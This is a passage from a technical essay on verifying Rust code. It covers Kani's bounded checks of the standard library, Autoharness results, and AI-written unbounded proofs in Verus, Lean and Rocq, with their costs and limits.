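If the contract only requires the result to be at most the original price, Kani considers every amount from 0 to 199 yen, and the check fails. With the rounding inequality, 179 is the only possible result, and the check passes. Someone who knows the shop's rule still has to supply the number 179. nwiizo would show the accounts department sample receipts and a refund slip before asking which formula they prefer.

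## From single functions to a whole codebase: the Rust standard library

Most of the checks described above covered one function or a small library. The largest attempt to check a whole Rust codebase is a campaign to verify the standard library, which comes with the language and provides code for numbers, text, lists, files and threads. Cook and colleagues, who run the campaign, counted 33,955 functions in the library. By March 2026, about 35% of them had passed a check for certain kinds of undefined behaviour, and about 3% had passed a check against a contract.

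Although the library is older than AI coding agents and programmers have tested it heavily, the obstacles the campaign met come mostly from the Rust language and Kani, so they would also arise in a large AI-written codebase. AI-written Rust also relies on the library. About 7,500 of the library's functions are unsafe, and about 3,000 more are safe abstractions, which contain unsafe code but are meant to prevent safe callers from triggering undefined behaviour. If one of them fails to do this, a program with no `unsafe` code of its own can still trigger undefined behaviour. Developers reported more than 74 such faults in the library over three years.

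### A contest with cash rewards

Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, launched the campaign in November 2024 as a public contest. Each challenge names a part of the library, the assumptions that a proof may make, the criteria for success and usually a reward. Anyone can submit a solution, which a committee reviews. Accepted proofs go into a separate copy of the library, where automatic checks (continuous integration) rerun all of them on every proposed change. By March 2026, the project had received more than 450 pull requests from at least 21 outside contributors.

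The most detailed outside account is by Le Blanc and Lam (2025), in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library*. They solved one challenge and proposed two others, but they don't run the campaign. In October 2025 they counted 27 challenges, with rewards of $5,000 to $25,000 where the organisers had set one. Nine had accepted solutions. Six used Kani, two used VeriFast, and one used random testing instead of proof. All but two of the challenges require only safety, so a solution doesn't have to show that the functions return the right results.

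Kani was the only tool at first, and three others have joined it:

| Tool | How it works | Challenges solved by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kani | Bounded model checking with CBMC | 6 |
| VeriFast | Proofs from detailed annotations about who owns which memory | 2 |
| Flux | Types with extra conditions, such as "a number below 10" | 0 |
| ESBMC | Bounded model checking with SMT solvers | 0 |

VeriFast can prove properties that Kani can't, including ones about linked lists of any length. Le Blanc and Lam noticed that contributors still chose Kani wherever it would work, because it is easier to use.

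A converter named Goto-Transcoder adapts Kani's GOTO programs for ESBMC. ESBMC can also try induction on a loop, proving that if a property holds for several passes in a row, it holds for the next. This could prove some loops correct without a bound. The ESBMC team told the Rust Foundation that ESBMC relies on Kani to translate the program correctly. Running ESBMC alongside CBMC can expose a mistake in CBMC, but a mistake in Kani's translation would affect both. The team hopes to make ESBMC an alternative to CBMC inside Kani.

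### Where hand-written proofs levelled off

In the first fifteen months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with function contracts, and more than 50 VeriFast proofs. The number of new contracts levelled off around October 2025. That month, Le Blanc and Lam counted 9,078 functions in `core` (the largest part of the library) that are unsafe or contain unsafe code, of which 361 (4%) had a Kani contract. In `std`, the part that deals with the operating system, 10 of 714 such functions had one.

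At a rate of 725 harnesses in fifteen months, it would take about 58 years to write one for every function, or about 18 years to write one for each of the roughly 10,500 functions that involve unsafe code.

Cook and colleagues conclude that manual proof can't cover tens of thousands of functions. The rate also depended on how many people took part and how much they were paid, and contributors may have done the easiest functions first. But even with ten times the effort, covering the whole library would have taken almost six years, and the library keeps changing.

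### How Autoharness works

The Kani team's response was Autoharness, a part of Kani that writes harnesses automatically. It goes through every function in a package and, where it can, generates a harness that calls the function with symbolic values. One of Cook and colleagues' examples is `wrapping_shl`, which shifts the bits of a number to the left. If the distance is too large, it wraps round, so shifting a 32-bit number by 33 places moves it by 1. The generated harness is equivalent to this:

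```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_wrapping_shl() {
    let number: u32 = kani::any();
    let places: u32 = kani::any();
    let _ = number.wrapping_shl(places);     // ignore the result
}
```

The check passes for all 2^64 combinations. Since the harness ignores the result, a version of `wrapping_shl` that always returned 0 would pass too.

Autoharness adds the harness to the MIR, the compiler's simplified form of the program, without changing the source files. When the library changes, the next run generates new harnesses, so nobody has to update the old ones.

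A function qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- It isn't generic.
- Kani can produce a symbolic value for each of its arguments.
- It isn't part of Kani's own code.

If an argument is a structure that Kani doesn't already support, Autoharness tries to build one by filling each field with a symbolic value. For an enum, a type with several alternative forms, it allows any form and fills in that form's fields. It skips the function if it can't fill a field.

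If the function has a contract, the harness assumes the precondition and checks the postcondition. Without a contract, the harness allows every legal value of each type, including values that no real program would build, such as the `Duration` with three billion nanoseconds. When such a value makes the check fail, the campaign records a missing contract rather than a bug.

### What happened to the 33,955 functions

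Autoharness produced 16,748 harnesses, 23 times as many as contributors had written by hand. Cook and colleagues' counts give a result for every function:

| Outcome | Functions | Share of the library |
|---|---|---|
| Harness passed | 11,970 | 35% |
| Harness failed | 4,778 | 14% |
| Skipped because the function is generic | 9,635 | 28% |
| Skipped because Kani can't produce an argument | 3,826 | 11% |
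| Skipped because the function belongs to Kani | 3,246 | 10% |
| Skipped for other reasons | 500 | 1% |

The total includes Kani's own functions because the campaign's copy of the library contains some of Kani's code. Without those functions, the share that passed rises to 39%.

Delmas and colleagues describe the campaign as having "over 16,000 harnesses verified per code change". This is misleading, because Kani runs 16,748 harnesses and 4,778 of them don't pass. Tautschnig (2026), a lead developer of Kani, used the right number in the summary of a RustConf talk that September, referring to over 11,000 functions. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, published the same month, still gave the March totals. Tautschnig was also due to announce the winners of the latest challenges in the talk, so the number of solved challenges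 is probably higher now.

The share checked against a contract is much smaller. Cook and colleagues report 989 functions, or 2.9% of the library, and call this the campaign's strongest guarantee. The total adds 295 automatic harnesses to 694 hand-written ones. This probably counts some functions more than once, because a generic function needs a separate harness for each type, and some automatic harnesses may check contracts that a hand-written harness already covers. Their graph of hand-written contracts shows only 492 functions with a contract in `core` and `std`, 450 of them verified. The graph leaves out `alloc`, the part of the library for heap data, so the true number is uncertain, but 2.9% is best read as an upper limit.

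### What the passes are worth

The pass rate depends heavily on the kind of function:

| Kind of function | Harnesses | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 | 17% |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 1,126 | 970 | 86% |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 | 93% |

Unsafe functions account for 28% of the harnesses and 80% of the failures. Most of these failures are probably not bugs, because an unsafe function usually has conditions that its callers must meet, and a harness without a contract doesn't enforce them. The automatic passes cover only about 11% of the library's unsafe functions, so coverage is lowest where the compiler checks the least.

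Safe functions with no unsafe code of their own make up 85% of the passes. Cook and colleagues consider the value of these passes unambiguous, because Kani follows every call a function makes, including calls into unsafe code. That is a good argument for functions that do reach unsafe code, but the paper doesn't give the number of such functions. Others never reach unsafe code, such as `Ordering::reverse`, which swaps "less" and "greater". The compiler already prevents undefined behaviour in these functions, so a pass adds little.

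Even some functions with unsafe code need almost no proof. Le Blanc and Lam studied `transmute`, which reinterprets a value's bits as another type. They found that 67% of the functions in their challenge that call it directly are trivially safe. For example, `as_bytes` reinterprets text as a list of bytes, which is safe because any pattern of bits is a legal byte.

The hardest passes to interpret are 622 unsafe functions that passed without a contract. None of them can trigger the faults that Kani looks for, whatever arguments they get. Yet somebody marked them `unsafe` for a reason, which may be a rule that Kani doesn't check, such as the aliasing rules. Or the danger may lie in a different function, as in this example, written as an illustration:

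```rust
pub struct Buffer { data: [u8; 16], len: usize }    // len must be at most 16

impl Buffer {
    pub unsafe fn with_len(self, len: usize) -> Buffer {
        Buffer { len, ..self }
    }
}
```

`with_len` only stores a number, so its harness passes. But if a caller sets the length to 1,000, another function that relies on `len` can read far past the end of the data. The standard library's `Vec` has a similar rule, that its length must never exceed its capacity, but Kani doesn't check that functions follow it. Cook and colleagues treat the 622 functions as candidates for human review, which seems right.

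### The bugs it found and the bugs it didn't

The campaign has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that the library's tests and Miri had caught such bugs before release. They think the work's main value is the guarantee for each function that passed.

Le Blanc and Lam suggest that confirmation bias may also have played a part, because contributors set out to prove the code correct rather than to find faults. For instance, a contributor whose harness fails may add a precondition and move on. Another likely reason is that most of the unsafe functions either failed or never had a harness.

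In November 2026, Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had found several memory-safety bugs in `std` and `core`. Some let entirely safe code trigger undefined behaviour. The lab used Hyenas, an AI system that scans code for vulnerabilities, and sorted the bugs by what the unsafe code had wrongly relied on:

- other code not panicking
- users' own implementations being correct
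- the underlying system behaving as expected

All three are hard for the campaign to check. For example, a sorting function may call a user-written comparison that panics halfway through the sort, or that puts A before B and also B before A. The library's unsafe code has to leave the list in a valid state either way. But Autoharness skips the sorting function if it is generic, meaning that it accepts any type and any comparison. For calls to the operating system, Kani needs a stub or a model, and the check can miss a bug if the stub or model behaves better than the real system.

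Bae's findings strongly suggest that tests and Miri had missed some bugs. The campaign's clean record is good evidence about the functions that passed but weak evidence about the rest of the library.

The campaign did find other mistakes, all since fixed. They include functions in `core` that should have been marked `unsafe`, incorrect safety comments, and documentation that was wrong about when a function panics. Contributors also found that some shift operations gave incorrect results, though through random testing rather than proof.

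### Generic functions and missing inputs

Generic functions are the largest group that Autoharness skips. Kani can check such a function only for one type at a time. There is no end to the types that a user might define, so someone has to choose which ones to try. The choice can matter, as in this illustration:

```rust
// how many values of type T fit between two addresses
fn count<T>(start: usize, end: usize) -> usize {
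    (end - start) / std::mem::size_of::<T>()
}
```

If the harness assumes that `end` is at least `start`, the function passes for `u8`, `u32` and `u64`. But it panics for types that take up no memory, such as the empty tuple `()`, because `size_of` returns 0 for them.

Contributors currently write nearly identical harnesses for several types, an approach Le Blanc and Lam describe as cumbersome and possibly incomplete. They think this may be good enough for `transmute`, which treats most types alike, but not for every function. VeriFast and Flux can prove a function correct once for all types, though they need more detailed specifications. Cook and colleagues suggest using Kani for functions that barely depend on the type and other tools for those that depend on how a type is laid out in memory.

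Another 3,826 functions take arguments that Kani can't produce, mainly pointers, references and complex library types. To create a symbolic reference, Kani would first need a value for it to refer to. If that value is a list, the harness also needs a maximum length. HarnessLLM avoids part of this problem by building inputs with a library's own constructors, but it needs existing tests to start from.

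Proofs that cover data only up to a fixed length often don't meet the contest's requirements. Le Blanc and Lam looked at 15 challenges on which nobody had yet made real progress. Ten of them, including those on `String`, `Vec` and text search, require proofs for data of any size, and six of the ten also involve generic types. For these, they recommend VeriFast or Flux.

Cook and colleagues point out that supporting generic functions and the missing arguments would remove the cause of 78% of the skips. But a function that gets a harness may still fail. If the newly covered functions passed at the same rate as the others, about 64% of the library would pass. That estimate is probably optimistic, since code with pointers and references tends to be harder to check.

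### Operations without Rust code

Some operations in the standard library have no Rust code for Kani to translate. Some of these are intrinsics, which the compiler supplies, such as `transmute`. Others come from the operating system or LLVM. Kani needs a model of each one that describes what it does in terms CBMC can handle.

Cook and colleagues found that models were missing for 71 intrinsics and 813 other functions. SIMD operations, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, account for 721 of the 813. One missing model can cause failures in every function whose harness can reach the operation. An inaccurate model is worse, because it can let a false proof pass.

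For SIMD operations, the campaign accepted weaker evidence. A team from the verification company Cryspen wrote models for 565 of them and compared each model with the real operation on random inputs. This testing exposed two bugs in the real code. It doesn't prove that the models are right, and Cook and colleagues don't count it as formal verification.

### Conditions that a contract can't easily state

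Some functions are safe only if certain things happened earlier in the program. `Rc` is a type that lets several parts of a program share one value and counts how many are using it. `Rc::into_raw` turns an `Rc` into a raw pointer, and `Rc::from_raw` turns it back:

```rust
let p = Rc::into_raw(Rc::new(5));
let a = unsafe { Rc::from_raw(p) };      // allowed

let x = 5;
let b = unsafe { Rc::from_raw(&x) };     // undefined behaviour
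```

Both pointers point to a 5, but `p` points into memory that `Rc::new` set up with a count next to the value, while `x` has no count. A precondition that checks only the pointer and the value can't distinguish them.

Similarly, Kani can partly check whether memory has been initialised. With an option turned on, it keeps a separate record of which bytes of the program's memory have been initialised. Le Blanc and Lam propose extending this record so that users can add their own labels, such as "came from `into_raw`". The extended record would have to track every pointer to the same memory accurately, which Kani's current version can't always do.

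Timing can also make a condition hard to state. In Rust, creating a misaligned reference is undefined behaviour even if the program never uses it. `slice::from_raw_parts` takes a pointer and a length and returns a reference to a slice. A postcondition that checks the reference's alignment comes too late, because a misaligned reference would already have caused undefined behaviour. For this function, the contract can instead require an aligned pointer as a precondition. In a longer function that calculates the address partway through, the check has to go inside the body, and contracts have no standard way to express that.

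### Threads

Two of the campaign's challenges are about concurrent code. One covers atomic types, which threads can update without a lock, and the other covers `Arc`, a version of `Rc` that threads can share. Neither had an accepted solution by March 2026.

Kani compiles concurrent code as sequential code, so it can't check for data races. Le Blanc and Lam attribute this limitation to Kani's own translation and don't think it is fundamental, since both CBMC and ESBMC can check concurrent programs.

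VeriFast can already prove that code has no data races, and its test suite includes a simplified `Arc`. The real `Arc` is harder to verify because it uses relaxed memory ordering, a faster mode in which threads can see each other's changes in different orders. A proof would need a precise model of which orders the hardware and compiler allow.

### Joining the proofs together

Each automatic harness checks one function and everything it calls. A proof without a contract covers every caller, so it can be combined with the other proofs without further work.

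A proof that assumes a precondition applies only when callers satisfy it, and Kani can check that they do only if the precondition is in a contract, not just a comment. Contributors can connect such proofs by hand, as with `gcd` and `TokenBucket::new`, but Autoharness doesn't. For most of the library's unsafe functions, the precondition is still only in a comment.

People also have to judge whether the contracts cover what the challenge asks for, because continuous integration only confirms that each proof still passes. Le Blanc and Lam report that Amazon staff did almost all of this reviewing. The project's scripts count functions that have contracts and harnesses but don't measure whether those are sufficient. Le Blanc and Lam suggest linking each piece of unsafe code to the completed challenge that covers it, to make gaps visible.

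### Keeping the proofs running

Rust has a new release every six weeks. The 33,955 functions are from a version dated 8 October 2025, so about ten more releases should have followed by December 2026. The campaign regularly copies the changes into its own version of the library and reruns the proofs. Autoharness can regenerate its harnesses, but someone has to repair any hand-written contract or invariant that a change breaks.

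Cook and colleagues want to move the contracts into the official library so that its developers maintain them along with the code. The Rust language team has accepted contracts as an experimental feature, and the Rust project has adopted a goal of adding safety contracts to the library. Cook and colleagues admit that they set aside far too little time for consultation and legal agreements. Simple technical changes stalled when they hadn't consulted the right people early enough, and agreements with other institutions took months.

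The number of harnesses created a problem of its own, because Kani has to translate the code for each one before the solver can start. The team made this step 3.97 times faster by running translations in parallel, reusing earlier results, choosing a better order and replacing some functions with stubs. A complete run now takes 69 minutes. Delmas and colleagues list the times for other projects that run Kani on every change:

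| Project | Harnesses | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Rust standard library | 16,748 | 69 minutes |
| Hifitime | 153 | 42 minutes |
| s2n-quic | 102 | 23 minutes |
| Firecracker | 34 | 21 minutes |
| lading, a load-testing tool | 22 | 2 minutes |
| zerocopy, a data conversion library | 10 | 3 minutes |
| x86_64, a library for low-level hardware access | 6 | Under 1 minute |
| rust-sel4, Rust support for the seL4 microkernel | 1 | 4 minutes |

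The number of harnesses doesn't reliably predict how long verification takes. Kani checks about four harnesses per second for the standard library but takes an average of 37 seconds per harness for Firecracker. Running harnesses in parallel explains some of the difference, but most of the standard library's harnesses also check small functions, whereas Firecracker's cover whole components such as the rate limiter. The list includes only projects that kept using Kani, so it doesn't show how many others tried it and found it too slow.

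Human developers can tolerate waiting an hour before merging a change, but that is a long time for an AI agent. At its peak rate of 1,300 lines a minute, Claude's translation of Bun would have produced about 90,000 more lines during one 69-minute run. An agent in a repair loop would have to run only the harnesses affected by its latest change and leave the full run until the end.

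## AI-written proofs without a bound

Some verification methods can prove a property for loops of any length, lists of any size and every type at once. Few projects used them, because an expert had to write most of the argument and could spend years on it. AI models can now do much of that writing. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced AI-written proofs about 123 open-source libraries. If such proofs become easy enough to produce, programmers may no longer have to accept proofs that hold only up to a bound.

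### Who writes the argument

When Kani checked the repaired `sum3`, the solver found the whole argument by itself. A deductive verifier needs a person or an AI model to supply the main steps, and a solver fills in the rest. Verus works this way for Rust. As *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) explains, a Verus program consists of ordinary Rust code, a specification, and proof hints such as loop invariants. Verus translates these into formulas for the solver Z3. This function adds up a list of at most a million bytes:

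```rust
fn sum(v: &Vec<u8>) -> (result: u64)
    requires v.len() <= 1_000_000,
    ensures  result <= 255 * v.len(),
{
    let mut total: u64 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < v.len()
        invariant
            i <= v.len(),
            v.len() <= 1_000_000,
            total <= 255 * i,
        decreases v.len() - i,
    {
        total = total + v[i] as u64;
        i = i + 1;
    }
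    total
}
```

The last invariant limits the total to 255 times the number of bytes read so far. It is true at the start, when both are 0, and each pass adds at most 255. The total therefore never exceeds 255 million, which fits in a `u64`. Kani would need 1,000,001 copies of the loop body to prove the same thing by unwinding.

Kani's loop invariants use the same induction as Verus, but Kani unwinds any loop that has no invariant, whereas Verus requires one. Verus also relies only on a called function's contract, not its code, so each proof stays small however large the program grows. Users can also prove lemmas, intermediate facts that later proofs reuse. In the `gcd` example, Z3 couldn't find the one value of `d` that it needed to prove that the result divides both inputs. A Verus user could supply that step as a hint.

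Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), demand a complete argument. Their core is a kernel, a small program that applies the basic rules of logic and accepts a proof only if every step follows from them. Here is the reason that three bytes fit in a `u16`, as a Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem fits (a b c : Nat)
    (ha : a ≤ 255) (hb : b ≤ 255) (hc : c ≤ 255) :
    a + b + c ≤ 65535 := by omega
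```

`omega` is a procedure that looks for proofs about sums and inequalities. It has to produce a full proof for the kernel to check, so a bug in `omega` can't make a false theorem pass.

Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The argument also applies to Verus, though Z3 is a far larger program than a kernel and so has more room for bugs. Kernels can have bugs too, so a presentation from Lean's developers (2026) recommends checking the same proof with several independently written kernels. Any disagreement exposes a bug in at least one of them.

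### A list of any length

The standard library's `LinkedList` shows what unwinding can't reach. Each element sits in its own piece of heap memory, with raw pointers to its two neighbours:

```rust
struct Node<T> {
    next: Option<NonNull<Node<T>>>,
    prev: Option<NonNull<Node<T>>>,
    element: T,
}
```

A Kani harness has to build a list before it can call the code being checked, so the proof only covers lists up to the longest one the harness builds. A loop invariant doesn't remove this limit, because Kani can give a variable an arbitrary value but can't create an unknown number of heap objects that point to each other correctly.

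One of the standard library challenges asked for proofs about `LinkedList` that hold for any length, and contributors solved it with VeriFast. VeriFast uses separation logic, an extension of Hoare's triples to programs with pointers. In a simplified notation, a definition like this describes a whole list:

```
list(p, before) =
       p is null
   or  ( p points to a node with prev = before and next = q
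         *  list(q, p) )
```

The definition refers to itself, so it fits a list of three nodes or three billion. The star means "and, in a separate part of memory", which rules out a list that loops back on itself or two nodes that overlap. To remove the first node, the proof unfolds the definition once. That leaves one node, which the code can free, and the rest of the list, which the code doesn't touch. The rule that justifies ignoring the rest is the frame rule:

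```
if     { P }      C  { Q }
then   { P * R }  C  { Q * R }
```

If the code C turns P into Q, it also does so when memory contains any separate part R, and it leaves R unchanged. Here R is the rest of the list, so the proof does not depend on its length. For a loop that visits every node, the invariant is that the remaining nodes still satisfy `list`.

The user has to give VeriFast the definition and mark where the proof should unfold it. Work like this made such proofs rare.

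### What proofs cost when people wrote them

Andrea Lattuada and colleagues tried Verus on several demanding systems in 2024, including a memory allocator for multithreaded programs and part of an operating system. The systems had 6,100 lines of working code and 31,000 lines of proof, about five lines of proof for each line of code. Tolmach and Klaus cite the seL4 microkernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C. Experts spent years on the machine-checked proof that it meets its specification.

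The Hifitime team wrote much less, adding 125 preconditions and postconditions to about 9,500 lines of code, or one for every 76 lines. At five lines of proof per line of code, the same library would have needed about 47,500 lines of proof. A Verus proof of Hifitime's contracts would probably need far fewer, though, because many of them require little more than that a number stay in range. The other project's Verus proofs had to cover threads that interfere with one another.

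AI first reduced this work for experts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed many difficult proof steps in Lean on its own, but still needed a researcher to guide it through the whole formalisation.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

The libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more entry points for the fuzzer, small functions that pass it arbitrary bytes. In C, an entry point looks roughly like this:

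```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzz test is already almost a proof harness. Anthropic and Theorem turned the property the fuzz test checks, that the call doesn't crash, into a theorem about every input, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

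EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the project's size at 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion lines for the same project. At either size, people can read only the theorems and the definitions behind them.

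The 64 MB limit is also a bound, but a very different one from Kani's. It lets a parser that reads one byte per pass run its loop about 64 million times, while BMC-Agent, which has AI agents guess contracts, starts with a bound of 4.

Google had been fuzzing the libraries continuously, so they were also a hard test of whether proofs could find bugs that fuzzing misses. According to Anthropic, Claude still found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A proof attempt on faulty code gets stuck at the fault, even if inputs rarely reach it.

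### How far those theorems reach

All the theorems are about crashes, so a library that decoded every image to a black rectangle would satisfy them. They also cover only code that the chosen entry points call, so a function that no fuzz test reaches could still have any kind of bug.

The proof covers a narrower environment than most users have. Anthropic and Theorem compiled each library into a single-threaded program, with all its dependencies built in, for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. The proof assumes a model of that processor, a model of how Linux responds to the program, and a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them at startup to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The study used musl, a much simpler C library.

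EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude couldn't prove. The 239 entry points are therefore only the successes, and they don't show how often Claude succeeded. Claude also patched the bugs it found, so some of the proofs presumably apply to repaired versions that users don't have yet.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much code a more common environment adds. Zellic, a security company, began the project with V12 in mid-September 2026, using AI models and human experts. Even a trivial C program runs a good deal of glibc's code before it reaches its own first line. One of the functions involved, `strcmp`, which compares two strings, has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V. The glibc version selected for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

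By the end of October, the team had a Lean proof about every run of one x86 program, from start to exit. The proof assumes a particular processor and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins. It covers only one small program, compared with Anthropic's 239 entry points, but much of the model of x86 and glibc should be reusable.

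### Proofs about what the program is for

By default, Kani checks roughly that code doesn't crash. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published AI-written proofs of much stronger properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied their system to libsignal, the mostly Rust library behind the Signal messaging app. One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.

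A person guides one AI agent in writing the specification. Other agents then write proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. A prover agent therefore can't succeed by weakening the theorem. The proofs apply to the unmodified library as compiled for ARM processors.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people do have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the ARM instruction set. At one line per second, reading those lines would take about seven hours, while reading the proofs would take 75 days. A reviewer would need far longer than a second to judge a line of cryptographic specification, but could still review them all.

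libsignal also suggests that a large body of Rust isn't out of reach. It is an unusual case, though, because cryptographers had already described in detail what the protocol should guarantee. An AI-written web application rarely comes with anything similar, so the choice of what to prove would still fall to its developers.

### Translating Rust into Lean

Machine-code proofs need no knowledge of Rust. Another route keeps more of the program's structure by translating the Rust source into Lean. A tool named Charon extracts the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas turns it into Lean functions. Take a function that adds one to a number:

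```rust
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

In safe Rust, no other part of the program can use the number while `add_one` is changing it. Aeneas relies on this to replace the change in memory with an ordinary mathematical function that takes the old value and returns the new one:

```lean
def add_one (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1#u32
```

`Result` allows for the case where the addition overflows. A person or an AI model can then state and prove that this never happens below the largest `u32`:

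```lean
theorem add_one_spec (x : U32) (h : x.val < 4294967295) :
    ∃ y, add_one x = ok y ∧ y.val = x.val + 1
```

The ownership rules thus do some of the work that separation logic does in VeriFast, and the proof never has to mention pointers.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes applying this method to production code in SymCrypt, the company's cryptography library. The team derives a formal specification from the text of a public standard instead of from the code, translates the Rust code with Aeneas, and proves that the translation meets the specification, with help from AI agents. These proofs establish functional correctness. The first releases cover ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3.

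Unsafe code breaks the assumption that Aeneas depends on. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* says that its pipeline handles safe Rust but code with unsafe blocks needs additional tools. Some code also has to change before translation, and for one function in Plonky3, a cryptography library, the company verified a rewritten version. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, also from Runtime Verification, applies the pipeline to Binder, the part of Linux that Android apps use to communicate. Charon extracted Binder's message-reading code without changes to its parsing logic, despite raw pointer casts and unsafe blocks. Where the company had to model something by hand, it added assertions to test the model against the real code.

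Anneal, from Google's zerocopy team, aims to fill the gap by extending Aeneas. A programmer or an AI agent can write the conditions for an unsafe function, and a Lean proof that the function is sound, in the comment above it. For `get_unchecked`, the condition would be that the index is below the length. The comment now gives this condition in English, but with Anneal a machine can check it on every change. Google intends the check to run about as often as a compile. It says that its coding agent, Antigravity, has written unsafe Rust and proved it sound this way. Runtime Verification, whose own experience is only with safe code, considers Anneal promising but still emerging.

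### AI-written Verus proofs

Verus proofs are shorter than full Lean proofs because Z3 fills in the routine steps. *KVerus* (2026) tests how well language models write Verus proofs in real projects. A proof in a large project often depends on definitions in other files and on lemmas already proved. KVerus finds these, adds them to the model's prompt, and uses Verus's error messages to refine the proof.

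KVerus succeeded in 51.0% of its attempts on benchmarks from whole repositories. It also verified 23 previously unproven functions in CortenMM, the memory-management code of Asterinas, an operating system kernel written in Rust. These proofs took 1,387 lines of proof code, about 60 per function, and made up 21% of CortenMM's proof code.

A success rate of about half is far lower than one might expect from the Anthropic and DeepMind results. The projects aren't comparable, since KVerus is a research tool from spring 2026, and the other two had newer models and the budget of a large AI company. But KVerus's success rate is probably closer to what an ordinary Rust team could have achieved at the time.

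### A counterexample or a stuck proof

Kani and Verus differ most when verification fails. Kani usually returns an input that causes the failure, whereas Verus marks the line it couldn't prove but usually gives no input. If someone deletes the second invariant, `v.len() <= 1_000_000`, from the Verus version of `sum`, Verus reports a possible overflow, although the code is correct and the limit is still in the precondition. This happens because, inside a loop, Verus by default uses only what the invariants state.

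A failed Verus proof can therefore mean that the code is wrong, that an invariant is missing or that Z3 needs another hint. If an AI model picks the wrong cause, it may rewrite correct code or spend hours trying to prove something false. *ExVerus* (2026) uses counterexamples to guide the repair of Verus proofs, which restores some of the feedback a bounded checker gives.

| | Kani | Verus | Lean, from Rust source | Lean or Rocq, from machine code |
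|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | A short harness | Contracts, invariants and lemmas | A specification and a full proof | A specification and a very long proof |
| After a failure | Usually an input to try | The line that Z3 couldn't prove | The step still to prove | The step still to prove |
| Trusted parts | Kani, CBMC, the SAT solver, the compiler | Verus, Z3, the compiler | Charon, Aeneas, the kernel, the compiler | The kernel, and the models of the processor and Linux |
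| After a code change | Run it again | Repair nearby hints | Repair the affected proofs | Repair the proofs, even after a compiler upgrade |
| Reach of a pass | Inputs up to a bound, or any number of passes with an invariant | Any number of passes, including some code with threads | Any number of passes, mostly in safe code | The whole compiled program, on one type of machine |

In every column, people also have to trust the specification. Machine-code proofs have the shortest list of trusted parts because they don't depend on the compiler. If the compiler introduces a bug, a machine-code proof fails because it checks the faulty instructions, while a proof about the Rust source would still pass.

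That advantage makes the proofs harder to maintain. Changing one line of Rust, or only upgrading the compiler, can change instructions throughout the program, and the old proof no longer applies. Verus has a milder version of the problem. Lean's developers recall that when Microsoft used Z3 to verify whole programs, small edits to the code could make valid proofs fail. Z3 relies on heuristics to search for a proof, and an edit can make the search take much longer. KVerus also has to handle changes in Verus itself, since a new version can reject old proofs.

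When code changes, a Kani harness without contracts has no proof argument to repair. The harness may need a higher bound or start to time out, but often the programmer can just run it again. For code that an AI agent rewrites many times a day, being able to rerun the same harness may matter more than the strength of the final guarantee.

### First filter or obsolete tool

On one view, developers will run bounded checkers first and attempt stronger proofs only on code that passes. No one can prove faulty code correct, so it makes sense to remove as many faults as possible before starting a proof that may take hours. Kani found the `try_fit` bug in seconds, whereas R2C2's unbounded proofs about short C-to-Rust translations take over 20 minutes and cost about $3 each. A harness that passes in Kani can also serve as the statement of the later theorem, as fuzz tests did for Anthropic.

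The opposing view is that unbounded proofs will replace bounded checkers altogether once agents can write them easily. Bounded checkers are attractive mainly because they avoid the need for invariants, and an agent that can write invariants doesn't need that advantage. If the agent can't complete a proof, it can write a test to look for a failing input. Deductive verifiers also already handle the main obstacles in the standard library campaign, such as generic functions and lists of any length.

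The closest thing to a direct comparison favours replacing bounded checkers such as Kani. R2C2 validated about three times as many translations as VERT, which uses Kani, and VERT raised false alarms on almost a quarter of the translations. A filter that rejects so much good code takes more time than it saves, although a better harness could avoid most of those alarms.

Whether a proof is worth its price depends largely on how fast that price falls and how often the code changes. A library such as libsignal, which millions of people rely on, can justify a long proof and its repair after each release. At several dollars per proof, one isn't worth writing for a function that an agent has just written and may soon delete. The zerocopy team is preparing for both cases by running Kani on every change and building Anneal.
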